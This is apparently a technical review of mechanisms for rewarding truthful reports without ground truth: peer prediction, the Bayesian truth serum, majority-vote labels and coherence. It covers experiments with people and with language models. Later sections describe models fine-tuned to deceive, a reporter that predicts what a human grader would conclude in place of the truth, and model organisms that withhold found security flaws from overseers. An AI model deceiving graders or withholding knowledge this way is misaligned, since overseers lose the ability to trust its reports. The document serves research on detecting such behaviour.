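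Paying for shared information therefore does not reward truth. Reversed reports earn as much as honest ones, because anyone who knows that the answers are reversed can recover the originals. Copying one source earns more than ten times as much as honest, independent reporting, but gives the operator less information. Two independent reports carry about 0.46 bits of information about whether the claim is true, compared with 0.28 for two copies of the same report. Counting letters earns as much as copying the source and reveals nothing about the claim.

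Reversal is the easiest of these problems to fix. Reporters have little reason to try it, since it earns no more than honesty, and under the agreement formula it scores poorly unless both reporters do it. A few questions with known answers would also expose it. A reporter with 80% accuracy gets at least six out of ten questions right about 97% of the time, and one who reverses those answers rarely does.

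### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in all the mechanisms above except output agreement, as long as their assumptions hold, but it is never the only one. If everyone else's reports do not depend on what they have seen, a person cannot earn more by looking carefully.

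If every buyer in the product example always gave a positive rating, each would earn −0.34, which is more than the average of −0.63 they would earn if everyone were honest. No buyer would gain by switching to a negative rating, so this is also an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names such equilibria as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is that the operator must know people's prior beliefs.

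Miller and colleagues suggest some defences against collusion. The operator can choose each person's peer at random after the reports are in, look for suspicious patterns and have an outside expert check some products. It can also make each rater pay for another rater's score, so that the payments add up to zero. Raters then cannot all gain by colluding, although it is unclear whether some could gain at the others' expense.

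Mechanisms that reward agreement beyond chance go further, because they give no reward when everyone gives the same answer to every question. Researchers call a mechanism strongly truthful if honest reporting earns more than any other equilibrium, except those that only relabel the answers, such as everyone swapping "yes" and "no".

Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu published a mechanism in 2023 that aims for this kind of guarantee on a single question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, describe a version that they use to evaluate and train language models. It has three roles. An expert forecasts the answer of one participant, the target, and then updates the forecast after seeing the answer of another, the source. If $P$ is the expert's probability, $A_s$ the source's answer and $A_t$ the target's, the source earns

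$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t).$$

The expert earns the sum of the same two logarithms, which is a proper score for both forecasts. The target earns nothing, but participants answer without knowing their role.

With the two reporters above, the source's report raises the expert's forecast that the target will give the same report from 50% to 68%. The source scores 0.44 bits if the target does so and −0.64 bits otherwise. An honest source scores $0.68\times0.44-0.32\times0.64$, or about 0.096 bits on average, which is the mutual information again. If the source lies while the target and expert remain honest, it scores about −0.30 bits on average.

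Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. They regard the assumption of a shared prior as the biggest barrier to practical use. They also prove an approximate version for people with different priors, which requires large groups of participants and experts drawn from the same population.

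These guarantees compare ways of reporting the information each participant is assumed to have. They do not cover two people who agree to copy a source or count letters, because those people are reporting other information.

### When a cheap signal pays better

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown turned this objection into a theorem. Their main example is students grading one another's essays. Judging an argument takes effort, but anyone can see an essay's length or its grammatical mistakes at a glance. If all the students grade by length, their grades will agree closely.

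The proof supposes that a mechanism can elicit honest reports of a signal that takes effort to obtain, such as a careful judgement, without knowing the signal's probabilities in advance. Suppose students can also see a second signal without effort, and its pattern across students is exactly the same. The operator sees only the reports, so it has to pay the same for either signal. The students are therefore all better off if they all report the second signal, because they avoid the effort.

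The theorem proves only that every mechanism of this kind fails in at least one situation. Careful judgements could still earn more if they agreed with each other more closely than any signal that takes no effort to observe. How often people would coordinate on a low-effort signal is an empirical question. Essay length is an obvious choice for students, but strangers seem unlikely to settle on counting letters unless they can communicate or learn from repeated payments.

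### Spot checks

An operator can often check a few answers. For example, a teacher can mark some of the essays, and a developer can pay someone to look up some of the library dates. The operator might then pay for agreement with the trusted answer when there is one and use peer prediction otherwise. Gao and colleagues compared this combination with a simpler rule that pays a fixed amount for every unchecked report.

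They found that the simpler rule needs fewer checks under conditions that cover all the mechanisms they examined. Under the fixed-payment rule, a person decides whether to make an effort without considering what anyone else does. If a report is checked with probability $p$, and effort costs $c$, careful reporting pays when

$$p\,(y_{\text{careful}}-y_{\text{cheap}})\ge c,$$

where $y_{\text{careful}}$ and $y_{\text{cheap}}$ are the expected payments for each kind of report if the operator checks it.

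Suppose the two reporters can either reach 80% accuracy with effort equivalent to 0.03 points per claim, or count letters with no effort. When the operator checks a claim, it awards points for agreement with the trusted answer beyond chance. A careful report then earns 0.30 points on average, and a report based on letter counts earns 0. Checking 10% of the claims is enough to make careful reporting worthwhile.

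If the operator uses the multi-task formula for the other claims, careful reporters earn 0.18 on each unchecked claim and letter counters earn 0.50. For careful reporting to pay better overall, the operator must satisfy

$$0.30\,p+0.18\,(1-p)-0.03\ge0.50\,(1-p),$$

which means checking more than 56% of the claims. Peer prediction makes honesty harder to enforce in this example because it subsidises the letter counters.

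The comparison depends on Gao and colleagues' assumptions that everyone sees exactly the same low-effort signal and that reporting it earns more than careful reporting when nobody checks. They also hold peer prediction to a demanding standard, requiring honesty to be at least as good for everyone as any other equilibrium. If people would not coordinate on the low-effort signal, peer prediction could work with fewer checks or none.

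Spot checks can also encourage people to state their probabilities honestly. A proper scoring rule remains proper if the operator applies it to a random 5% of the answers, because multiplying every expected score by 0.05 does not change which report is best. But people must not be able to tell which answers the operator will check. If the operator can check only the easy questions, and people recognise them, the checks give them no reason to be honest on the hard ones.

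Another design, by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues, reduces direct checking by arranging students in a tree. Teachers check the top layer, and peer prediction compares each lower layer with the one above it. If the top layer has a strong enough incentive, honesty is the only equilibrium. A fixed reward with spot checks has worked in a peer-grading system that Wright and colleagues studied over three years of a large class.

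### Experiments with people

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum by asking people which names and terms on a list they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, so claims to recognise them were false. In one experiment, 117 students saw their earnings after each item. Some received a flat payment and others a payment based on their truth-serum score. Half of each group also received 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

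| Payment | Real items recognised | Invented items "recognised" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 58% | 24% |
| Flat payment plus 25 cents per item | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum plus 25 cents per item | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum cut false claims even when lying brought an extra payment. But it could not correct sincere mistakes. In the truth-serum group without the extra payment, about 54% of people said they recognised "interjunction", an invented term that sounds like "interjection".

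The scores also depend on other people's honesty. In an earlier experiment, Weaver and Prelec calculated truth-serum scores for a group that earned a bonus for claiming to recognise items but received no truth-serum payment. Claiming to recognise an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average and denying it 0.08, so the truth serum would have rewarded false claims in that group.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* argues that most experiments of this kind do not test the mechanism itself, because the researchers tell people that honesty will maximise their earnings. In one experiment, people reported coin tosses and dice rolls and earned more for reporting heads and high numbers. Telling them about an algorithm that detects truth-telling reduced exaggeration, but showing them their scores had little further effect.

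Weaver and Prelec therefore ran a version with no explanation of the payments and no request for honesty. The 27 participants claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, more than the earlier truth-serum group but fewer than the group with a flat payment. They also made fewer false claims as the survey went on, which suggests they learned from the payments. This is better evidence for the mechanism, but the sample was small and the payments were based on answers from the earlier, mostly honest group.

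Some other results are encouraging. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. One group earned more the better it predicted what a team of expert forecasters would say. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of a group with no accuracy incentive, and about as accurate as those of a group scored against actual outcomes. But participants may have assumed the experts would be close to the truth, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest than payment based on ordinary peers. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on a public polling website and found that the two could perform similarly.

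The clearest failure comes from *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues. Each player in a group of three or four received a random sweet from the same house and reported it as one of two kinds. The house had one of two known mixtures, so a player's own sweet gave a clue about the other players' sweets. The groups played 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of everyone's earlier reports.

Under the first payment rule, honest reporting earned an average of $0.91 per round, while a group whose members all said "M&M's" earned $1.50 each. The share of games in which everyone used that strategy rose from 8% to about 46%, and at most 5% of games ended with everyone honest. The second rule paid the same whether players agreed on "M&M's" or "gummy bears", and in 36% of games everyone ended up saying "gummy bears".

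The researchers then tried rules that removed those equilibria or made them pay very little. Players mostly stopped coordinating on a single answer, but no game ended with everyone honest, and some players appeared to answer at random. When players earned a flat $0.90 per round and played alone, two thirds reported honestly throughout.

The game was a hard test for peer prediction because honesty took no effort and players could easily learn from one another. A flat payment would probably do worse if honest answers required hours of research. But as in training by reward, players could try different strategies many times and keep the ones that paid.

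## Peer prediction and agreement rewards applied to language models

Several research groups have used peer prediction, or simpler rewards for agreement, to train and evaluate language models. Neither method needs an answer key. However, a training algorithm can try far more strategies than people in an experiment can, including dishonest ones that earn high rewards.

### An expert that predicts another model's text

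Qiu and colleagues gave language models all three roles in their mechanism. A source model scores well if its answer helps an expert model predict a target model's answer. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target.

The prompt describes the source and target as two students, Alice and Bob. It shows the expert three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers record the probability the expert assigns to the exact text Bob wrote, and repeat the process with Alice's answers removed. Alice's score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, which the researchers can compute without asking the expert whether any answer is true.

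The answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long, including the reasoning, so wording can affect the score more than the conclusion does. Suppose Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's "1931" from 0.3 to 0.9, which adds 1.1 to her score. If it also makes each of 500 other tokens in his answer 1% more probable, that adds another 5.0.

Their theorem for people with different priors specifies how large the groups must be. With probability $1-\delta$, nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ by lying alone, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

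$$16K\log\left(K+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right),\qquad K=\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}.$$

Here $I_0$ bounds how strongly one answer can predict another, $L_0$ bounds how far priors can differ, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. If $I_0+L_0=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a question with four options requires about 720 participants and 720 experts. Free text of up to 1,000 characters requires more than 700,000 of each. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the guarantee does not cover its results.

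### Undoing a deception

Qiu and colleagues combined seven datasets into 37,079 questions from 85 domains, all requiring free-form answers. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on a judge model's ratings from 1 to 10 instead restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

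Recovering from deception is easier than learning new facts. Three of the four participants were honest copies of the original model, so a score that marked down the odd answer would usually prefer an answer from an honest copy. DPO then taught the deceptively fine-tuned model to answer as the original had. The deceptive fine-tuning may have hidden Llama's knowledge without erasing much of it.

The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. Qiu and colleagues take this to suggest that the scores may also suit models that have never trained on them. But this result also means the experiment provides no evidence that peer prediction can teach a model facts it did not already know.

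### Small experts and large participants

The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones when experts and participants differed in size. Judge models did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

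Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends more on the source's answer than a strong expert, which can often predict the target's answer alone. An honest answer from the source therefore improves the weak expert's predictions more, and a deceptive one harms them more.

The pattern is not entirely regular, though. In one test, two copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered each question, one honestly and one deceptively:

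| Expert | Questions on which the honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |

The 3B expert did worse than a coin toss, while the 7B expert did almost as well as the small experts. So a developer would need some questions with known answers to choose an expert, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

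Honest mistakes were harder to detect than deception. The next table shows how each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

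Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. This can explain only part of the result. If the scores followed a bell curve, with every answer in the top half right and every answer in the bottom half wrong, the correlation would still be about 0.8. The mismatch also doesn't explain why the correlations are negative for the two largest experts.

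Averaging the scores by subject gives a stronger overall correlation with accuracy, 0.50, but the correlation varied from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In general knowledge, which includes the library date, higher accuracy tended to go with lower scores.

### When the other models are wrong too

The theorems cover the case where one participant lies while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7B expert, the deceptive answers scored higher once at least half the group was deceptive. With a 360M expert, a participant still generally did better by switching to honesty, even when the other three were deceptive.

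Copies of one model can produce the same effect without colluding. Suppose they all learned from a web page that the library opened in 1931, when it opened in 1934. The expert at first gives a 30% chance that the target will answer "1931", then raises it to 90% after another copy says 1931, so that copy scores 1.1. If a better-informed source says 1934 and the expert's estimate for "1931" falls to 10%, that source scores −1.1 even though its answer is correct.

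The researchers partly addressed this by testing participants from different model families, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and small experts still did well. They got similar results with the model that Wen and colleagues had trained to argue for answers to story questions, whose misleading behaviour came from preference training rather than a prompt. These tests show that the scores do not depend entirely on copies of the same model writing alike, but they do not show what happens when honest models from different families share the same error.

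### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two wrong models chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

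Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. So replacing weak participants with stronger ones may make the participants' errors less independent.

Suppose the 60% arises because each question has one especially tempting wrong option, which accounts for about three quarters of wrong answers. On a question that peers get right 30% of the time, the right answer would match a peer's answer 30% of the time and the tempting one 53% of the time, so a reward for agreement would favor the tempting one. If the wrong answers were spread evenly, each wrong option would match only 23% of the time, and the right answer would earn the most.

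Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely outcome gives every sensible forecast a large error. The lower correlation among people suggests that this doesn't fully explain the similarity between models, though the human figures come from other research and may involve different questions.

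In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining answers helps when there is no way to check them. They sampled 25 answers per question from each of five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and tried five ways of combining them. None of these methods consistently beat a single answer, and none did better than chance on questions about events after the models' training data ended.

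One of the five methods, based on the Bayesian truth serum, chooses the answer that is more common than the respondents predicted. It works when a minority knows the truth and knows that most people will be wrong. On a set of yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test for experts, the opposite of this method's choice was right 80% of the time. That test is unusually difficult for any form of voting, because its creators rejected questions that leading models could answer. On the other datasets, the opposite choice did about as well as chance.

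Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Models can therefore agree because of shared habits as well as shared knowledge.

Agreement can still be useful when models' wrong answers differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) took 12 candidate answers per question from one strong model and selected among them by their agreement with other models. This was more accurate than choosing the strong model's most common answer on all seven benchmarks. In the best case, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7%. The paper attributes the gain to the models making different errors.

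This is more likely on some mathematics problems. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' tests on AIME competition problems, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, the most common wrong answer made up 20–63% of a model's errors. On an easier set of problems, it made up 65–87%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every model that is wrong gives it.

### Peer elicitation games

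Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models judge whether a fourth model's answers were right, and scored the judges against each other. For two judges, the program counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs and arranges the counts in a table:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det M=ad-bc.$$

Here $a$ and $d$ count the agreements on "wrong" and "right", and $b$ and $c$ count the two kinds of disagreement. The program divides the questions into two sets, computes the determinant of each set's matrix of counts, and multiplies the two determinants to give the reward. If one judge always gives the same verdict, each matrix has a row or column of zeros, so the reward is zero.

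Like other measures of shared information, the reward can be higher when judges copy a common source than when they answer honestly, and it stays the same on average if they reverse every verdict. Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, and assess eight questions split evenly into two groups, where right and wrong answers are equally likely. Their average reward is about 1.2 if they are honest, but 9 if both copy one source that is 80% accurate.

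Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, and argue that this holds because the judges process each question separately. But running two models separately does not remove shared errors they learned from similar data. In their study, one judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as the answerer, and another was also built on a Qwen model.

The method does not change the models' parameters. It adjusts the judges' probabilities over ten rounds and then takes a majority vote:

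| Benchmark | Best single judge before | Best rival method, majority vote | Peer elicitation, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise gains of about 10 points or more over a baseline on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but the gains over the best judge before the procedure were 4 and 8 points. On GPQA, which has four options per question, all the methods did worse than random guessing. The results on the other benchmarks suggest that models can benefit from each other's knowledge, but they do not show what happens when all the judges accept the same falsehood.

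### Scoring reviews without their style

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same formula as Qiu and colleagues to evaluate reviews of academic work. A review scores well if it helps a language model predict another reviewer's text. To reduce the influence of style, GPT-4o first rewrites and summarises both reviews. One version of the score also gives the predicting model the abstract of the reviewed paper, so that a review gains little by repeating it.

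On about 180 student reviews, this version had a correlation of 0.48 with an instructor's grades, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge. Without the rewriting or the abstract, the correlation was 0.30.

The mutual-information scores were harder to inflate than those from the GPT-4o judge. When Xu and colleagues replaced real reviews of conference papers with invented ones based only on the abstract, GPT-4o's scores rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while the mutual-information scores that took account of the abstract fell by 0.57. Adding meaningless sentences raised GPT-4o's scores slightly but did not raise the mutual-information scores.

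Information available to everyone can still inflate the score. Several large models outscored human reviewers when the predicting model had only the paper's abstract, but human reviewers scored highest when it also had a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated. Much of the models' advantage apparently came from repeating the authors' points.

Xu and colleagues warn that if every reference review came from GPT-4o, the method could rank GPT-4o first. A false criticism that GPT-4o tends to make would then help predict the references and raise GPT-4o's score.

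### Training on a joint answer

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models together. The models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's answer $y_N$. For an earlier answer $y_i$, the score is

$$r_i=\log p(y_N\mid x,y_i)-\log p(y_N\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $p$ is the probability given by the model that wrote $y_i$. After training, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems.

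It is less clear that the peer-prediction score caused the gain. Each earlier model trains on its own answer with a weight of $\sigma(-r_i/3)$, which is 0.27 when $r_i=3$ and 0.73 when $r_i=-3$. Training on an answer makes it more likely, so this formula reinforces less informative answers more strongly, although its purpose is to correct models that disagree with the group. The gain may come mainly from the turns in which a model trains on the group's answer, and those turns reinforce that answer even when it is false.

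### Majority votes as labels

A developer can also apply output agreement to a single model by treating its repeated answers as a group of peers. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples many answers to a question and uses the most common one as the label. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise.

In the library example, the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.3 and seven other years 0.1 each. Among 64 samples, 1931 is the most common answer more than 95% of the time, so rewarding the majority answer pushes the model towards always naming 1931. If these probabilities are calibrated, accuracy rises from 16% to 30% without an answer key, as much as it would with a correctness reward. But the model then gives the same answer every time despite a 70% chance that it is wrong, so the level of agreement among its samples no longer shows how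 uncertain the answer is.

Taking more samples does not help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers, where the most likely answer is wrong whenever a sample is right less than half the time. If each sample is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 15 samples gives the wrong label 79% of the time, and a vote of 65 gives the wrong label about 95% of the time.

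Training then makes the early leader harder to overtake. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes each answer by its logit, the number from which the model computes its probability. If $N_a$ of $G$ samples give answer $a$, and the leading answer has a share $f$, the basic update changes the logit in proportion to

$$\frac{N_a}{G}\,\big(\mathbb 1\{a=\text{leader}\}-f\big).$$

With ten samples, three naming 1931 and seven each naming a different year, the update is +0.21 for 1931 and −0.03 for each of the others. The paper counts a question as decided once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the question sets where training continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer.

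Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that voting often strengthens a model's existing bias, and propose giving more weight to answers whose reasoning steps the model is confident about. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single majority label discards information about the other answers. Using more of that information may help when the correct answer is well reasoned but in the minority. If the model is confidently wrong, however, wrong answers can still receive more votes or more weight than the correct one.

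### The truth serum as a training reward

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to make a model less likely to give in to users. For each true-or-false question, the model writes 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". As in the original mechanism, one part of the reward is for answers that are more common than predicted, and the other is for accurate predictions.

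The test compared answers to 100 questions with and without a user's stated opinion. Training reduced the share of questions on which SmolLM3-3B changed its answer from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy when users stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Without a stated opinion, accuracy fell by two percentage points, so the model had become better at sticking to its answers but had not learned more facts.

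The same training had little effect on sycophancy in three of four other models. It also used about 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on labelled examples, which reduced changed answers to 1%.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in large groups and under their assumptions, honest responses earn more on average than sycophantic ones. By "honest" they mean faithful to the model's own belief, which may be false. If the model believes the library opened in 1931 when it actually opened in 1934, the proof doesn't show that answering 1934 would earn more. A group that reverses every answer earns as much as an honest one. The researchers expect training to keep the model from reversing its answers because it starts out closer to honesty and partly reversed answers earn less.

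The experiments do not fully support the proposed explanation of why the reward works. Rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward did, although the prediction score does not depend on the response's own answer. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to every question. It then never changed its answer under pressure, but its accuracy was about 50%.

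### Coherent labels

A set of answers can also be scored by how well the answers fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation, which searches for labels that predict each other and do not conflict. The version for large datasets works like this:

1. A pretrained model labels all the examples, for instance by marking claims true or false.
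2. The program resolves contradictions between the labels.
3. It divides the examples into groups, fine-tunes a model on all but one group, and has that model relabel the remaining group. It does this for each group in turn.
4. It resolves any new contradictions, trains the model on the revised labels and repeats the process.

Marking every claim true makes the labels perfectly predictable, so predictability alone would not be enough. A rule that the library cannot have opened in both 1931 and 1934 prevents that labeling.

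*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method, debate and similar procedures have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. The paper explains their success by treating coherence as a preference for labels that the pretrained model can describe briefly. The model has already learned much about which answers go together from pretraining, so the procedure as a whole does use outside information. If a model already has a concept but its individual answers are unreliable, the procedure can help it apply the concept consistently.

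Coherence helps much less with an isolated fact. A library opening in 1931 is consistent with a fiftieth anniversary in 1981, but an opening in 1934 is equally consistent with an anniversary in 1984. If 1931 is wrong but appeared more often in the pretraining data, the search will probably choose it and then change the anniversary to match.

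## Claims that no grader can check

A developer without an answer key can reward agreement and coherence instead. Answer keys are missing for several reasons, which affect what other rewards still work.

### Why checking fails

Some work is too hard for the grader to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check everything. Hales and colleagues then rewrote it in a formal language, and by 2014 proof-checking programs had accepted all of it. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step against a few fixed rules, so developers can now reward a model for correct proofs that no mathematician could read through. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. Work outside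 mathematics and some software usually has no such checker. For a plan to reorganise a hospital, developers can only score the parts that someone can test, or ask people what they think of the whole.

Evidence can also disappear or stay private. If a fire destroyed the town library's records, a correctness reward would have nothing to check the model's answer of 1931 against. A developer could still use a proper scoring rule to train the model's confidence on towns whose records survive, but the towns that lost theirs may be smaller and less written about. If the model is right about 30% of the surviving cases and 15% of the lost ones, confidence learned from the surviving cases will be twice as high as it should be for the lost ones. Peer prediction may help if several residents independently remember the library opening.

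Experts with the same evidence may still disagree, as when reviewers choose between research proposals. A developer can ask the model what share of experts would prefer a proposal and score the forecast against their votes. This reward depends on a fact about the experts, so the best forecast matches their votes even if most of them are wrong.

Some of a model's claims about itself are easier to check than others. A log can show whether the model opened a file of test answers, but not why it chose a particular answer. Researchers can also compare a stated probability with the model's other behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many responses, then tested how much of those beliefs' predictive power a single stated probability could recover. It recovered over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. A capable model's stated probability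 therefore seems to reflect the same belief that guides its other responses, though that belief may be false.

Other questions have no agreed factual answer, such as whether the council should have closed the library. Developers can reward accurate premises, such as the number of people who used the building, and valid reasoning from them. A preference reward can cover the rest, but it then teaches the model the graders' values. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks for the kinds of argument used in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI, where experience gives little practical feedback.

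### Reporting the truth or predicting the grader

Sometimes a model has information that its grader cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report such information. In their example, an AI system controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond, and a model predicts what the security camera will show under each possible plan. Some plans protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that picture, the model presumably has to infer that someone will tamper with the camera.

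The obvious method is to add a part that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on human labels. The problem then arises as follows:

1. People label only scenes that they fully understand, so every label is right.
2. One possible reporter looks up what the model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. Christiano and colleagues call this the direct translator.
3. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.
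4. In every labelled scene the person's conclusion is true, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward.
5. In a scene that would fool a person, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.
6. The training data contains no scenes of that kind, so the reward favours neither reporter.

Mistaken labels favour the simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 scenes and make the same predictable mistake in 50 of them. The simulator reproduces the mistake and scores 10,000, while the translator scores 9,950. Discarding the difficult scenes removes this advantage, but the two still score the same on the rest.

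The argument does not predict which reporter training will produce. That depends on which one the training algorithm learns more easily.

### Whether honesty is easier to learn

One reason for hope is that the honest translator may be simpler than the simulator. The translator only has to look up something the model has already computed, while the simulator needs a model of how a person thinks. Developers could strengthen this advantage by penalising complexity.

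Christiano and colleagues reply that the advantage may not last. As the predictor grows, translation can become more complex, while simulating a person does not. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, the reporter has to work out which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. Beyond some size, simulation could be simpler. Language models may reach that point early, because pretraining on human text has already taught them to predict what people would write.

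A penalty on computation time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator also has to do a person's reasoning. The penalty fails if that reasoning is easy to imitate on the training scenes. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of scenes would make the reasoning hard enough to imitate, and they leave this for further research.

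Developers could also compare answers across scenes. Suppose two scenes are nearly identical, but in one a fake screen tears and reveals the theft. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably simulating a viewer. But a reporter might also learn to make its false answers consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter that simulates a viewer can earn that reward by choosing at random among the situations that fit the video.

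Better labels help up to a point. Someone could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera and label the scenes from their own knowledge. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get those scenes wrong, but one that imitates a viewer who considers every trick a person could devise would fail only when the tampering relies on something no human understands.

All these objections describe worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible model on which it would fail, even an unlikely one. Christiano still estimated a roughly 50% chance that some method works in every case. Only experiments can show how ordinary language models behave.

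### A bet on transfer

A developer who trains a model on checkable questions and uses it on uncheckable ones is betting that it has learned to report what it knows. To test that bet, the experimenters need to know more than the grader:

1. Choose a grader with limited skill or information, and train the model on questions that this grader judges correctly.
2. Train a second copy on correct answers to a wider range of questions, to find out what the model is capable of knowing.
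3. Test the first copy on questions where the grader makes predictable mistakes and the second copy answers correctly.

On the test questions, a direct translator gives the true answers and a human simulator gives the answers the grader would give. If the test used only harder questions, a wrong answer could come from either dishonesty or ignorance, and the test results could not show which.

In a related test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the models' internal activations on prompts where the models were truthful. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But the truth may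 have been easier to find than in a model that learned to mislead people during ordinary training, because a single name triggered the mistakes.

Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built more difficult test cases, using models that look for security flaws in code and withhold their findings when the overseer appears not to know the answer. Finke also trained the models to keep detecting flaws while resisting attempts to extract the findings, and the strongest model resisted much better than earlier ones. Researchers can use such models to test whether a method recovers withheld knowledge, but not to measure how often ordinary training produces models that withhold it.

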